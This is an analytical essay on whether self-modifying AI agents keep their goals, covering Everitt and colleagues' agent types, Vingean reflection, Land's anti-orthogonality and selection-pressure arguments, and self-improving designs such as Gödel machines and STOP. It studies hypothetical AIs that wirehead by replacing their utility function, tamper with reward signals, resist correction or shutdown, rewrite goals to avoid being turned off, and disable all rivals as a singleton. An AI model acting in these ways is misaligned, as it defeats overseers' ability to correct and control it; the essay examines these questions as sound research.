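An AI whose goal is for people's lives to go well has good reason to keep that goal when it rewrites itself, because a successor with a different goal would help people less. It is less clear what a program told only to "become a better optimiser" should do, because it could either become more skilful at reaching its targets or switch to easier ones.

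### Present goals and future goals

In the goal "increase my power to get what I want", "what I want" can mean what the agent wants now or whatever it will want later. Saving for retirement is ambiguous in the same way, since the money could be for the boat someone wants today or for whatever they turn out to enjoy at seventy. For an agent that can edit its own wants, the two readings can require opposite actions.

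Suppose the agent wants power to achieve its future goals. A panel of twenty switches has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible settings, and nobody will touch it. The agent foresees that the panel will stay in its present jumbled setting, so it rewrites its goal to rank that setting alone at the top. If all settings have the same size on Yudkowsky's measure, the outcome is now the best of 2²⁰ and scores 20 bits, the highest possible score. The agent has done no work and is no better at anything. It also has no further use for a faster computer or a better search method, because its score can't rise. As with the pure goal, every ranking is self-confirming, and an agent that can choose its ranking will choose one that the world already satisfies.

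An agent that can't foresee the outcome does slightly worse. If two settings are equally likely, it can rank one first and the other second, and expect 19.5 bits. It could gain the remaining half-bit either by forcing its first choice or by finding out in advance which setting will occur.

The agent can still score bits with very little effort if the sizes describe what would happen without any optimisation, as Yudkowsky may have meant. An outcome that is certain to happen anyway then takes up the whole space and scores 0 bits. But the agent can toss a coin twenty times, store the results in its memory, and adopt the goal of having exactly that string stored there. If each memory cell would otherwise have been equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, the string scores 20 bits. If longer strings count for more, the agent will want more memory to fill with coin tosses, so its goal reduces to accumulating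 hardware.

An agent that wants power to achieve its present goals would refuse both tricks. Suppose it now wants as many of the twenty switches on as possible, and ten are on. Ranked by that goal, the present setting scores only about 0.8 bits. Adopting a goal that this setting already satisfies would turn no more switches on, so the agent would keep its goal and look for a better way to reach the switches.

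The agent can reason like this only because it already wants the switches on. If it wanted only the power to achieve its present goals, it would have the pure goal, which is empty or arbitrary. The present-goal reading therefore keeps the agent from swapping its target for an easier one, but the agent needs a first-order goal to have a target at all.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analysed the same distinction mathematically. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and its next policy or utility function. It can make any change at any time, which exaggerates what a real system could do. They argue that this exaggeration is harmless for their purpose, since an agent that would not use an unlimited power to change itself would not use a limited one either.

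"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it calculates the value of its future.

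Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function, u₂ the one it will have after its first choice, and so on. Let h₁, h₂ and so on stand for everything that has happened by the end of each step. A "hedonistic" agent maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γ × u₃(h₂) + γ² × u₄(h₃) + …

so it judges each step by the utility function it will have by then. "Ignorant" and "realistic" agents both use their present utility function throughout:

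u₁(h₁) + γ × u₁(h₂) + γ² × u₁(h₃) + …

When predicting what will happen, the ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself, while the realistic agent recognises that its new policy will choose them.

Suppose the medicine-maker gets a utility of 0.6 per period and γ is 0.9. It is considering two rewrites, which would take effect after the current period. One would keep its goal and raise its utility to 0.8 per period through better planning. The other would make it regard everything as perfect and stop making medicine. The table shows how each kind of agent would value its options, assuming the hedonistic agent foresees how its successor will act.

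| Option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Same goal, better planning | 7.8 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Everything counts as perfect | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent abandons medicine for a goal that gives it a score of 1 at every step. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any hedonistic agent, because no policy can do better. The result holds whether or not the agent foresees its successor's behaviour. They warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would aim only to survive and keep receiving perfect scores, and might be hard to stop.

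The ignorant agent values the options equally because it overlooks the effect of a rewrite on its later actions. It therefore has no reason to choose the upgrade, and it might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent takes the upgrade and refuses to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function.

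Bill Hibbard showed in a related 2012 proposition that an agent able to modify itself has an optimal policy that never does so. Everitt and colleagues point out that other optimal policies may still modify the agent, and that the proposition also holds for ignorant agents. By an ignorant agent's calculations, wrecking its own circuits can be just as optimal as leaving itself alone. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

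An agent that wants the power to achieve whatever goals it has in the future is hedonistic in this sense, and the new goal it picks depends on how it measures success. A goal that every outcome satisfies perfectly earns full utility, but it scores 0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure because all outcomes tie. An agent that measures success in bits will instead adopt a very specific goal that happens to be satisfied already.

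### What the theorem assumes

Unlike a self-improving optimiser, the agent in the theorem already makes the best choices it can, so no rewrite could improve them. The table's figure of 7.8 for better planning comes from applying the realistic agent's formula to an imperfect planner, and the calculation assumes that the agent can correctly predict what the upgrade will do.

Another assumption is that the agent's changes to itself affect its utility and what it observes only through its later actions. This fails if people can read its code and treat it differently as a result. Suppose a program wants as much capacity as possible at the end of the eighth period in the build-or-harvest example. If it builds throughout, its capacity will reach 256. Suppose also that its makers offer 10% more capacity to any program that wants to make medicine. A medicine-maker with ten periods also builds for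 the first eight, so the program could adopt that goal and finish the eighth period with about 282.

This program isn't hedonistic, because it judges the offer by a fixed measure that it has now. It gives up its goal because a successor with any of many other goals would build capacity just as fast. An agent that wants power can therefore be less attached to its goal than one that wants medicine, which would refuse a similar offer to start wanting capacity for its own sake. The capacity-seeker would also refuse if it cared about its capacity at the end of the tenth period. A medicine-maker stops building by the end of the ninth, so even with the bonus it would have at most about 563 at the end of the tenth, compared with 1,024 for a program that never stopped.

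The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that tampers with its evidence. A realistic chess player won't replace its utility function, but it might alter the chessboard program to report wins, as the reward-seeker did with the delusion box. Even when the theorem applies, designers may not want the agent to preserve its utility function. If they gave it the wrong one, it would resist correction. If they intended it to learn its values gradually by changing its utility function, it would prefer to modify itself to stop learning.

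In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard proposes handling goals that depend on people's judgements with a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time. An AI that judged next year's world by this year's opinions would gain nothing by changing people's opinions later. This applies the present-goal reading to people's values instead of the agent's own, and it has the same drawback, since the AI would ignore anything people had learned in the meantime.

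### Trusting a smarter successor

A person who could predict every move of a chess grandmaster could play as well as the grandmaster. Similarly, an agent that could work out everything its more capable successor would do would not need the successor. An agent that does need one must decide whether to trust it without knowing its choices in advance. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a paper on it by Fallenstein and Soares, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents as one part of ensuring that the outcome of an intelligence explosion is in line with human interests.

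Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) models an agent that will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals. These agents then approve others like themselves, like tiles repeating across a floor. If approval requires proof, the agents run into the Löbian obstacle described earlier, which is the difficulty of proving that a successor's proofs are sound.

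Agents that reason with probabilities may escape this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and tries to build on it. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. The paper studies updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

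In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they find the result unsatisfying. Because the agent has already settled all its future choices, it has no independent later self to trust, so the result avoids the problem of Vingean reflection without solving it.

Another version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that is 90% sure it will choose red on the other occasion expects $4.50 from red and $1 from green, so it chooses red. If it reasons like this both times,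 it gets $5 when it could have had $10. It would benefit from a rewrite that made it choose green. Demski and colleagues have to assume that such cases don't arise to prove that this version won't modify itself, and they call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

Both results also assume that an agent's utility depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. An agent that wants power to achieve its future goals violates this assumption. Suppose two agents both leave the panel of twenty switches alone. One has adopted the present setting as its goal and scores 20 bits, while the other wants all the switches on and scores 0.8. Their behaviour is identical, but their scores differ because they rank the settings differently.

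An agent that cares only about its successor succeeding by the successor's own standards has less to check before trusting it. An agent that wants to make medicine has to check that its successor is capable and also wants to make medicine, whereas this agent needn't check what its successor wants. But it can skip that check only because it has given up on preserving any particular aim, and it could always satisfy its goal by building a successor that wanted whatever was going to happen anyway.

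If the agent fixes a measure of power in advance, it will find it harder to trust its successor than the medicine-maker does. Once the successor is running, the medicine-maker can count doses, and a low count is evidence that something has gone wrong. Power includes what the successor could do in situations that never arise, so a successor might pass a hundred tests in route planning and medicine and still fail at a task nobody thought to set. Much of its power may also lie in its ability to build a better successor, whose power may lie in the one after that. As with the button that nobody presses, each agent can rely on a later one to deliver, and an agent that wants only power has nothing like a count of doses to show whether this reliance was justified.

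### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

The usual argument for goal preservation is that abandoning a goal is irrational. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (having good reasons for the ends themselves), and note that Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not violate means-rationality, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

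In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all that day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting any goal of hers when she stops work.

The argument resembles a debate in philosophy about what having an end requires. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, supports the "wide-scope" view, on which a person must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. Someone who wants to run a marathon but won't train can meet this requirement by training or by giving up the marathon.

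A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and keeping her goal is a necessary means to making it blue. Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection, and answer that abandoning the goal can't make her fail at it while she still has it, because the failure comes only afterwards. The critic responds that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means, whether or not any failure follows while she has the goal.

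The critic seems right about goals like Marian's. She wants the wall to be blue, and that goal isn't limited to the time when she cares about the wall. Some wants are limited in this way. A person who wants cake only when hungry loses nothing if their appetite goes before the cake arrives. Wanting power to achieve whatever goals one will have is similar, since it gives an agent no reason to mind losing any particular goal. The timing argument is therefore more convincing for the future-goal reading of the program's instruction than for the goal of making medicine.

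Southan claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't prohibit AIs from changing their goals. In the discussion, he says he is not predicting that they will, and he accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. His claim is compatible with the tendency to keep present goals that Thorstad cites from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, since an agent can be biased towards doing something that rationality doesn't require.

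The argument also doesn't threaten the theorem about realistic agents, which assumes that the agent judges its whole future by its present utility function. It remains an open question whether advanced AI systems will have goals of this kind. One participant in the discussion expects they will, partly because people do and partly because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems without them. Southan finds this plausible but replies that it relies on assumptions about how AI will develop, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to apply even to minds very unlike ours.

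### Keeping a goal approximately

An agent might also allow its goal to change a little at a time. For example, it could aim to help the sick and to refine the details of that aim as it learns more, while keeping to the aim's spirit. This would let it correct mistakes that a realistic agent with a fixed utility function would preserve, but small revisions can add up to a large change in the goal.

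Suppose the first revision changes what the agent would do in 10% of the situations it might face. If each later revision changes half as much as the one before, the agent will never differ from the original in more than 20% of situations. There is no such guarantee if the changes shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of the first one, and so on. After a hundred revisions, the agent could differ from the original in as many as 52% of situations, although the hundredth revision affected only 0.1% of them. After about 12,400 revisions, it could differ in all of them, even though each version was almost identical to the one before.

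Even when the revisions settle down quickly, the later versions are mainly consistent with each other. An early mistake about what helps the sick could become permanent if later changes are too small to undo it. The agent can still compare each revision with its original aim by checking whether sick people are recovering. An agent that began with only "improve my goal, then fulfil the improved version" would have nothing to compare its revisions with, so it could approve any series of changes, including one that ended with the panel of switches exactly as it started.

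## Whether competition favours minds that value intelligence itself

An agent that lets its goal drift can approve any change to itself, but competition may eliminate some of the resulting versions. If the agent ended up wanting a panel of switches left unchanged, a competitor that kept improving could soon take its customers and electricity. Competition might also rank improvements at different tasks, which the goal "become a better optimiser" doesn't do. Where deliveries pay twice as well as medicines, programs that adopt the rewrite for route planning will earn more and can buy more computers. After a while, most of the surviving programs will be good at planning routes.

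Nick Land thinks that in the long run competition favours minds that want intelligence for its own sake, and that no other final goal will last. If he is right, every self-improving mind will eventually have something like the goal of increasing its own optimisation power.

### Land's case

Land argued against the orthogonality thesis in a series of posts on his blog, *Xenosystems*. He starts from the instrumental goals that Omohundro identified, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Defenders of the thesis accept that these help with almost any final goal. Land goes further, claiming that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", so there are no other goals for them to serve.

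One of Land's reasons is historical. He writes that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value" (quoted in Malcolm Pollack, *Of Machines and Monkeys*, 2017). Hypertrophy means overgrowth. The taste for food, parental love and perhaps even the sense of justice exist because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. Land sees no prospect of finding a terminal value that arises any other way.

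Land also thinks that intelligence is the only aim that can sustain itself. A mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gets better at pursuing its aim each time it succeeds, whereas any other aim takes resources away from improvement. Other aims also depend on intelligence, since a superior mind would solve any problem better than we can. Land calls this mind Pythia, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. He concludes that if we need Pythia to get everything else we want, then Pythia is what we really want.

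His argument from competition is that an intelligence that works on improving itself will outcompete one that pursues anything else. The argument doesn't depend on whether the result is good or whether anyone chose it.

In an older thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill them. In Land's post "Will-to-Think", the pill would instead greatly increase his intelligence but might also change his values. Gandhi can't predict the changes, because only someone who has taken the pill could think them through. For Land, the choice depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. People who say there is have presumably thought about it, so they are relying on thought to justify limiting thought, which Land calls "self-destructively contradictory".

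### Origins, dependence and the pill

Pollack finds the historical claim plausible. But a means that has become an end is a real end, as money is for a miser. The same process has also produced many other ends, including friendship, revenge and stamp collecting, so the history gives no reason to expect intelligence to replace them all. Pollack's conclusion is almost the opposite of Land's. He says that if no purpose stands above nature, he can choose whatever goals he likes, such as loving his neighbour. Land could reply that such goals will not survive, but that reply relies on the argument from competition.

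The philosopher Reza Negarestani attacks the Pythia argument in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic published on the website Triple Ampersand. He points out that needing oxygen to write doesn't mean he really wants oxygen rather than writing. The argument seems to work only because the meaning of "want" shifts from having a goal, to needing something to reach it, to truly desiring that thing. Land also alludes to the economist Böhm-Bawerk's idea of roundabout production, in which a longer chain of preparation can raise output, as when someone spends a month building a boat to catch more fish. Negarestani replies that such a detour is still only a means to the original goal.

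The claim that only intelligence can sustain itself needs a measure of intelligence. Without one, a mind that wants only more intelligence can't tell whether it has succeeded, just like the program with two possible rewrites. The goal can be stable if intelligence is measured by, for example, speed at a fixed list of tasks. But Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to any utility function, so an agent that foresees the effects of its changes has as much reason to preserve a goal of making medicine as a goal of becoming more intelligent.

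One reader of Land's post objected that Gandhi has more options than taking or refusing the pill. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what preserving his values would mean. Even with only two options, his answer may depend on the odds. Suppose he expects to save 100 lives without the pill. With it, he has an 80% chance of keeping his values and saving 300 lives, and a 20% chance of changing so much that he causes 1,000 deaths. Taking the pill would then save a net average of 40 lives (240 − 200), fewer than 100, so he should refuse it. If the chance of a bad change were 5%, the average would be 235 and he should take it.

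Gandhi relies on thinking in both cases, but he never has to value it above people's lives. An accountant can use a calculator to work out that a better one isn't worth the price without contradicting herself. Land might answer that Gandhi isn't intelligent enough to foresee the changes, so he can't know the odds. But then thinking gives him no more reason to take the pill than to refuse it. He also can't simply defer to the wiser person he would become. Patients defer to doctors because they expect doctors to want them to recover, but the pill makes it doubtful that Gandhi's later self would want what he wants now.

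### What it costs to keep a goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Land's conclusion without relying on the pill. The post accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, and that an AI could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it. It denies only that realistic training, self-modification and competition are likely to produce a goal as narrow as making paperclips. It argues that, among agents that survive and improve themselves in rich environments, those whose goals naturally involve greater intelligence, more options and better models of the world have a systematic advantage.

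The proposed reason is that keeping a narrow goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, and an agent that understood physics far better than we do would have to keep translating it into new terms. The agent would also have to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it wants them only because of an accident in its training. It would have to reject changes that made its motives more adaptable, while defending itself against rivals that don't have these burdens.

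The essay draws some support from human history. Evolution gave us desires for food, sex and status, but an alien looking at the Large Hadron Collider would not guess that its builders were pursuing any of these. In intelligent animals, a desire for status has led to rockets, category theory and "people ruining their lives over chess". This is good evidence that a goal need not keep its original, literal form as its owner becomes more intelligent, but much weaker evidence that goals move towards intelligence itself. The essay's other examples, which include monasteries, animal welfare and concern for fictional characters, suggest that human goals have spread in many directions.

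An agent whose goal was intelligence would also have to translate that goal when its world-model changed. Like "paperclip", "intelligence" is not a term of basic physics, and Legg and Hutter's measure can rank agents very differently depending on the choice of reference machine. An agent that kept one measure through every change in its world-model would face the kind of burden that the essay attributes to the paperclip-maker. It could avoid this burden by calling whatever helped it survive "intelligent", but its goal would then be survival.

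Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" is a middle position between orthogonality and Land's "diagonal" view, in which greater intelligence moves all minds towards the same goal. Taylor thinks both are wrong. As *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* summarises her argument, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. Some of what we call values depends on the agent's concepts and the limits of its reasoning, so it changes as the agent learns.

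Suppose an AI wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven, then becomes intelligent enough to discover that there is no heaven. It can't keep its goal exactly as it was, but its greater intelligence doesn't determine how the goal changes. It might comfort the dying, persuade people to live as though heaven existed, or do nothing.

Taylor's view fits the human examples better than Land's does. It also affects how to read the evidence that, according to the essay, would count against the anti-orthogonal view. Such evidence would include increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets when their understanding of the world changes radically, or self-modifying systems protecting arbitrary goals that they have inherited. Both Land and Taylor would need to explain such stability. Goal drift, however, would favour Land over Taylor only if goals that began far apart drifted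 towards intelligence.

### Growth at 10% and 9.9%

A small cost can have large effects when growth compounds. Suppose one agent puts everything into growth and gains 10% per step, while another spends one-hundredth of its gains on paperclips and grows by 9.9%. If they start equal, the first will be about 2.5 times as large after 1,000 steps:

(1.1 ÷ 1.099)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5

The result is very different if the number of computers the goal requires doesn't grow with the agent. Suppose the second agent starts with 100 computers and permanently assigns one of them to keeping track of what counts as a paperclip. Only the other 99 contribute to growth, but they and any computers they add grow by the full 10%. The second agent could also assign no computers to its goal until growth ends.

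| Steps of growth | Lead if the goal takes 1% of all gains | Lead if the goal takes one computer | Lead if the goal takes nothing until growth ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10 times | 1.01 times | None |
| 1,000 | 2.5 times | 1.01 times | None |
| 10,000 | About 8,900 times | 1.01 times | None |

The bottom row appears to support Land strongly, but physical growth could not continue for that long. At 10% per step, a single kilogram of hardware would become more than 100 billion times as heavy as the Sun after only 1,000 steps. Skill might continue to improve after matter ran short, although nobody knows how far. If the agents were instead spreading through space, the volume they controlled would increase with the cube of the distance they travelled. An agent that moved 1% more slowly would control about 3% less volume, however long they travelled.

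A lead of 1% could still be decisive if the contest ended in a war that the larger side always won. But an agent that wants paperclips can foresee this too, so it has reason to put everything into growth until the war is over, just as the medicine-maker builds before it harvests. During the contest, it would act the same as an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake, so competition could not favour one over the other.

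The essay's author accepts that a paperclip-maker can do science and gather computers first. But he or she replies that this explains only how it behaves for a while, whereas selection also tests whether its motives hold up under reflection, new concepts and unforeseen events. This reply moves the argument from the disadvantage of making paperclips to the disadvantage of remaining an agent that wants them. The second column of numbers shows that such a disadvantage may be real but hardly matter. It would matter if keeping the goal required an ever-growing share of the agent's resources or repeatedly ruled out important improvements, but the essay doesn't show either.

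Competition of this kind would, however, eliminate some goals. An AI that cares about the 1,000 patients alive today can't spend 1,000 steps growing before it helps anyone. It has to use some of its resources to help them early, so a rival that doesn't care about them can overtake it. An agent that discounts the future heavily has the same disadvantage. Selection for growth therefore favours agents whose goals allow them to wait, including those that want paperclips in the distant future.

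### What selection selects for

Negarestani distinguishes between a trait that the winners happen to have and one that selection favoured. Suppose that three companies enter the delivery market with planning programs that are identical, except that the richest company's program also values intelligence for its own sake. If that company drives out the others, every surviving program will have this goal, but the company may have won because of its money. To show that selection favours the goal, we would need to know how the goal affected the outcome, and what would have happened to a similar company whose program had a different goal. Negarestani thinks Land skips this step and assumes that whatever won is what the system was selecting for.

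He also argues that winning justifies nothing. A price, for instance, can reflect scarcity or coercion, so it still needs interpreting. This is a fair objection to Land, who welcomes the outcome he predicts. But it does not refute the central claim of the 2026 essay, because a prediction about which minds will survive could be true even if the survivors were dreadful.

Survival may not require intelligence. One commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are very successful because they suit their environments. Small programs could copy themselves quickly using almost no resources, and could take useful mechanisms from competitors much more reliably than animals can pass on DNA. Huge numbers of simple, varied programs might then defeat a few very intelligent ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment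 faster than they could adapt.

That reply shows that greater intelligence sometimes wins, but not that more is always better, because thinking takes time and energy. A program that earns $10 a day and uses $6 of electricity makes a profit of $4. A simpler program that earns $7 and uses $1 of electricity makes $6, so it can pay for more copies of itself. Another commenter argued on these grounds that selection works against unnecessary intelligence, long deliberation and needlessly detailed models of the world.

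It is also unclear how far natural selection applies to AI. *The Selfish Machine* describes an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun (2019) that AI systems have no reason to develop a human-like drive for dominance, because they are not products of natural selection. The usual response is that such a drive could arise as an instrumental goal. Developers and customers also choose which systems to keep, much as breeders select dogs. Customers who pay for medicine would soon abandon a program that spent all its income on improving itself and delivered none. Such a market would favour some self-improvement, but it would select against a program with no other goal.

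### A winner with no rivals

Competition can also end if an AI with a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, becomes powerful enough to disable all its rivals. Such an agent, called a singleton, could then spend its resources on that goal without losing ground to anyone. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this possibility as the crux of the dispute, because an AI with a narrow goal might have to win only once.

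The author answers that a singleton can't stop thinking, because it has to repair itself, watch for new threats and prevent its descendants from turning against it, all of which require a great deal of intelligence. The author also finds the scenario close to contradictory, because the agent is reflective enough to conquer the world but not to notice that its goal is a product of its training.

But the singleton could notice this and keep its goal anyway. Parents can learn that evolution gave them their love for their children without loving them any less. The essay accepts that an AI can understand human morality without adopting it. Similarly, an AI can understand where its goal came from without giving it up. The singleton's need for security only gives it an instrumental reason to be intelligent. If defence takes 30% of its resources, it can use the other 70% to make paperclips.

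The descendants are a more serious problem, since copies with slightly different goals could start a new contest. Suppose that rogue copies increase by 10% per step, and that the singleton finds and removes 20% of them after each round of growth. Their number then falls by 12% per step, because 1.1 × 0.8 is 0.88. Removing just over 9% per step would be enough to stop them from spreading. The singleton might fail if the rogue copies learned to hide, so its rule isn't guaranteed to last. But selection can't change the goals of a population if the variants keep disappearing. The essay's author accepts that an early singleton with a narrow goal would make the anti-orthogonal view much less comforting.

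### Rivals who can read an agent's goal

Competition can also change an agent's goal without replacing the agent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and has reached roughly human intelligence. Its programmers are frightened and may turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no reason to keep its promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. This serves its original goal, because it will make more paperclips if nobody turns it off.

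Changing its goal to influence others is useful to an agent only if it cares how they will treat it and they can see at least part of the goal. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it has little reason to do this. An AI with a few powerful neighbours might alter its goal to make its promises or threats believable. Suppose two agents will get $100 if they can agree how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. An agent that visibly hates getting less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. But if both agents change their goals in this way, they will get nothing.

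A series of changes to an agent's goal can end in disaster by its original standard, even if each change is sensible when the agent makes it. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker form an alliance and adopt a goal that gives half its weight to each product. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so they agree. The paperclip-maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by also making itself unwilling, when it joined the alliance, to accept any later change that was bad by its original standard.

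Miller and colleagues also consider an extreme environment, where many AIs compete for the resources they need to survive and a slight disadvantage is fatal. All have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. Each AI can devote part of its utility function to influencing others, for example by valuing loyalty to its allies. An AI that devotes 51% to this will attract better allies than one that devotes 50%, so each has reason to devote slightly more than its competitors. The survivors end up devoting close to 100% and have given up nearly everything else they wanted.

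Miller and colleagues come closest here to Land's prediction that competition will leave only one goal, but the goal is different. All the AIs in this environment have the same technology, so none can survive by inventing something better. They differ in how well their goals suit them to dealing with each other. A mind that cared more about its own intelligence than about its allies would be at a disadvantage.

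The survivors also do not have to share a single goal. Miller and colleagues describe a population of aggressive and passive AIs, in which an aggressive AI does better only while enough of the others are passive. Suppose the AIs meet in pairs to dispute a resource worth 10. An aggressive AI takes all of it from a passive one, two passive AIs get 5 each, and two aggressive ones fight and lose 5 each. If half the population is aggressive, both kinds get an average of 2.5 per meeting. If more than half are aggressive, the passive ones do better, so both kinds can survive indefinitely.

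The AIs might also agree to keep p well below 100%, which would let them keep much of what they originally wanted. Since their goals are partly visible, each could check to some extent that the others were complying. But an AI could still cheat by making a change that only one neighbour could see, and using that neighbour's help to get ahead of the rest.

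## What self-improving programs are built to maximise

The AIs in these contests are imaginary, but researchers have designed and built programs that rewrite their own code. Such a program needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep, so its designers have to specify what counts as better, which the instruction "become a better optimiser" does not define.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical design that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The software has two parts at first. One deals with the outside world, for instance by controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own initial code and a utility function. The usual choice of utility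 is the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's lifetime. The designers write the axioms that define which inputs count as reward and specify the resources each computation uses.

The proof searcher examines possible rewrites until it proves a statement of this form:

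u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

The machine then runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side covers every rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine won't accept a small improvement if it would do better by waiting. It also needs no separate program to improve the part that makes improvements, because a proof that a rewrite raises total future reward already covers the effect on later rewrites.

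This machine improves itself only to get more reward. Like the medicine-maker, it should stop upgrading itself once too little time is left for an upgrade to increase its total reward. It also judges any change to its utility function by its current utility function, so it is "realistic" in Everitt and colleagues' sense.

If the machine had the pure goal of power, which gives every outcome a value of 0, no rewrite could be strictly better than the present program, so the machine would never change. Schmidhuber mentions an alternative version that accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse. With this goal, that version would adopt the first rewrite for which it found such a proof, whatever the rewrite did.

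Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore any change that it can't prove to be an improvement. Some improvements are unprovable for the reasons Gödel identified, and others would take too long to prove. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about unprovable improvements either. But people often adopt a change because it worked in a trial.

### Scoring programs by the programs they write

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) scores a program by its ability to produce better programs, which sounds much more like the goal of increasing one's own optimisation power. It uses a finite set of programs, each of which writes other programs with fixed probabilities. The current program writes a new one, and the system switches to the new program if it has a better score.

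A program's score is the average number of attempts the system will need to get from that program to a target program, so lower scores are better. The number of attempts depends on which programs the system accepts along the way, which in turn depends on their scores. Wang avoids this circularity by starting from the target, which has a score of 0. At each stage, the method finds the unscored program from which the system can reach the target in the fewest attempts on average, passing only through programs that already have scores, and makes that number its score.

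In Wang's example with four programs, P1 is the target. P2 writes P1 75% of the time, so it needs 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, attempts on average. P3 writes each of the four equally often. It would need 4 attempts if the system accepted only P1, but it needs 2.67 if the system also accepts P2 and continues from there. P4 never writes P1 but often writes P2, and it needs 3.06 attempts.

P1 is the best only relative to the chosen target. If the target is P4 instead, the order is reversed, as the last column of the table shows.

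| Program | What it writes | Score if P1 is the target | Score if P4 is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Itself 97%, each of the others 1% | 0 | 37.3 |
| P2 | P1 75%, P3 25% | 1.33 | 8 |
| P3 | Each program 25% | 2.67 | 4 |
| P4 | P2 58%, itself 42% | 3.06 | 0 |

"Better at writing better programs" therefore ranks programs only after someone has chosen a target program. Wang assumes that the target has already been chosen using a separate measure of what makes a program good. The definition's circularity is harmless because the target's score stays at 0 whatever the other programs' scores are. The agent that valued only its next position had no such fixed value.

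Wang also ran simulations with up to about a million programs. When the simulations started from a program that wrote all the others equally often, the number of attempts grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs. But calculating the scores took longer than checking every program to find the best one. Wang suggests testing each program on sample design tasks instead, and the systems that researchers later built around language models do something similar.

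### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early system of this kind around OpenAI's GPT-4. Its central part is an "improver", a program that takes a piece of code and a utility function for scoring it, and asks the language model for better code. The score of an improver I is the average utility of the solutions it returns:

score(I) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ u(I(u, s))

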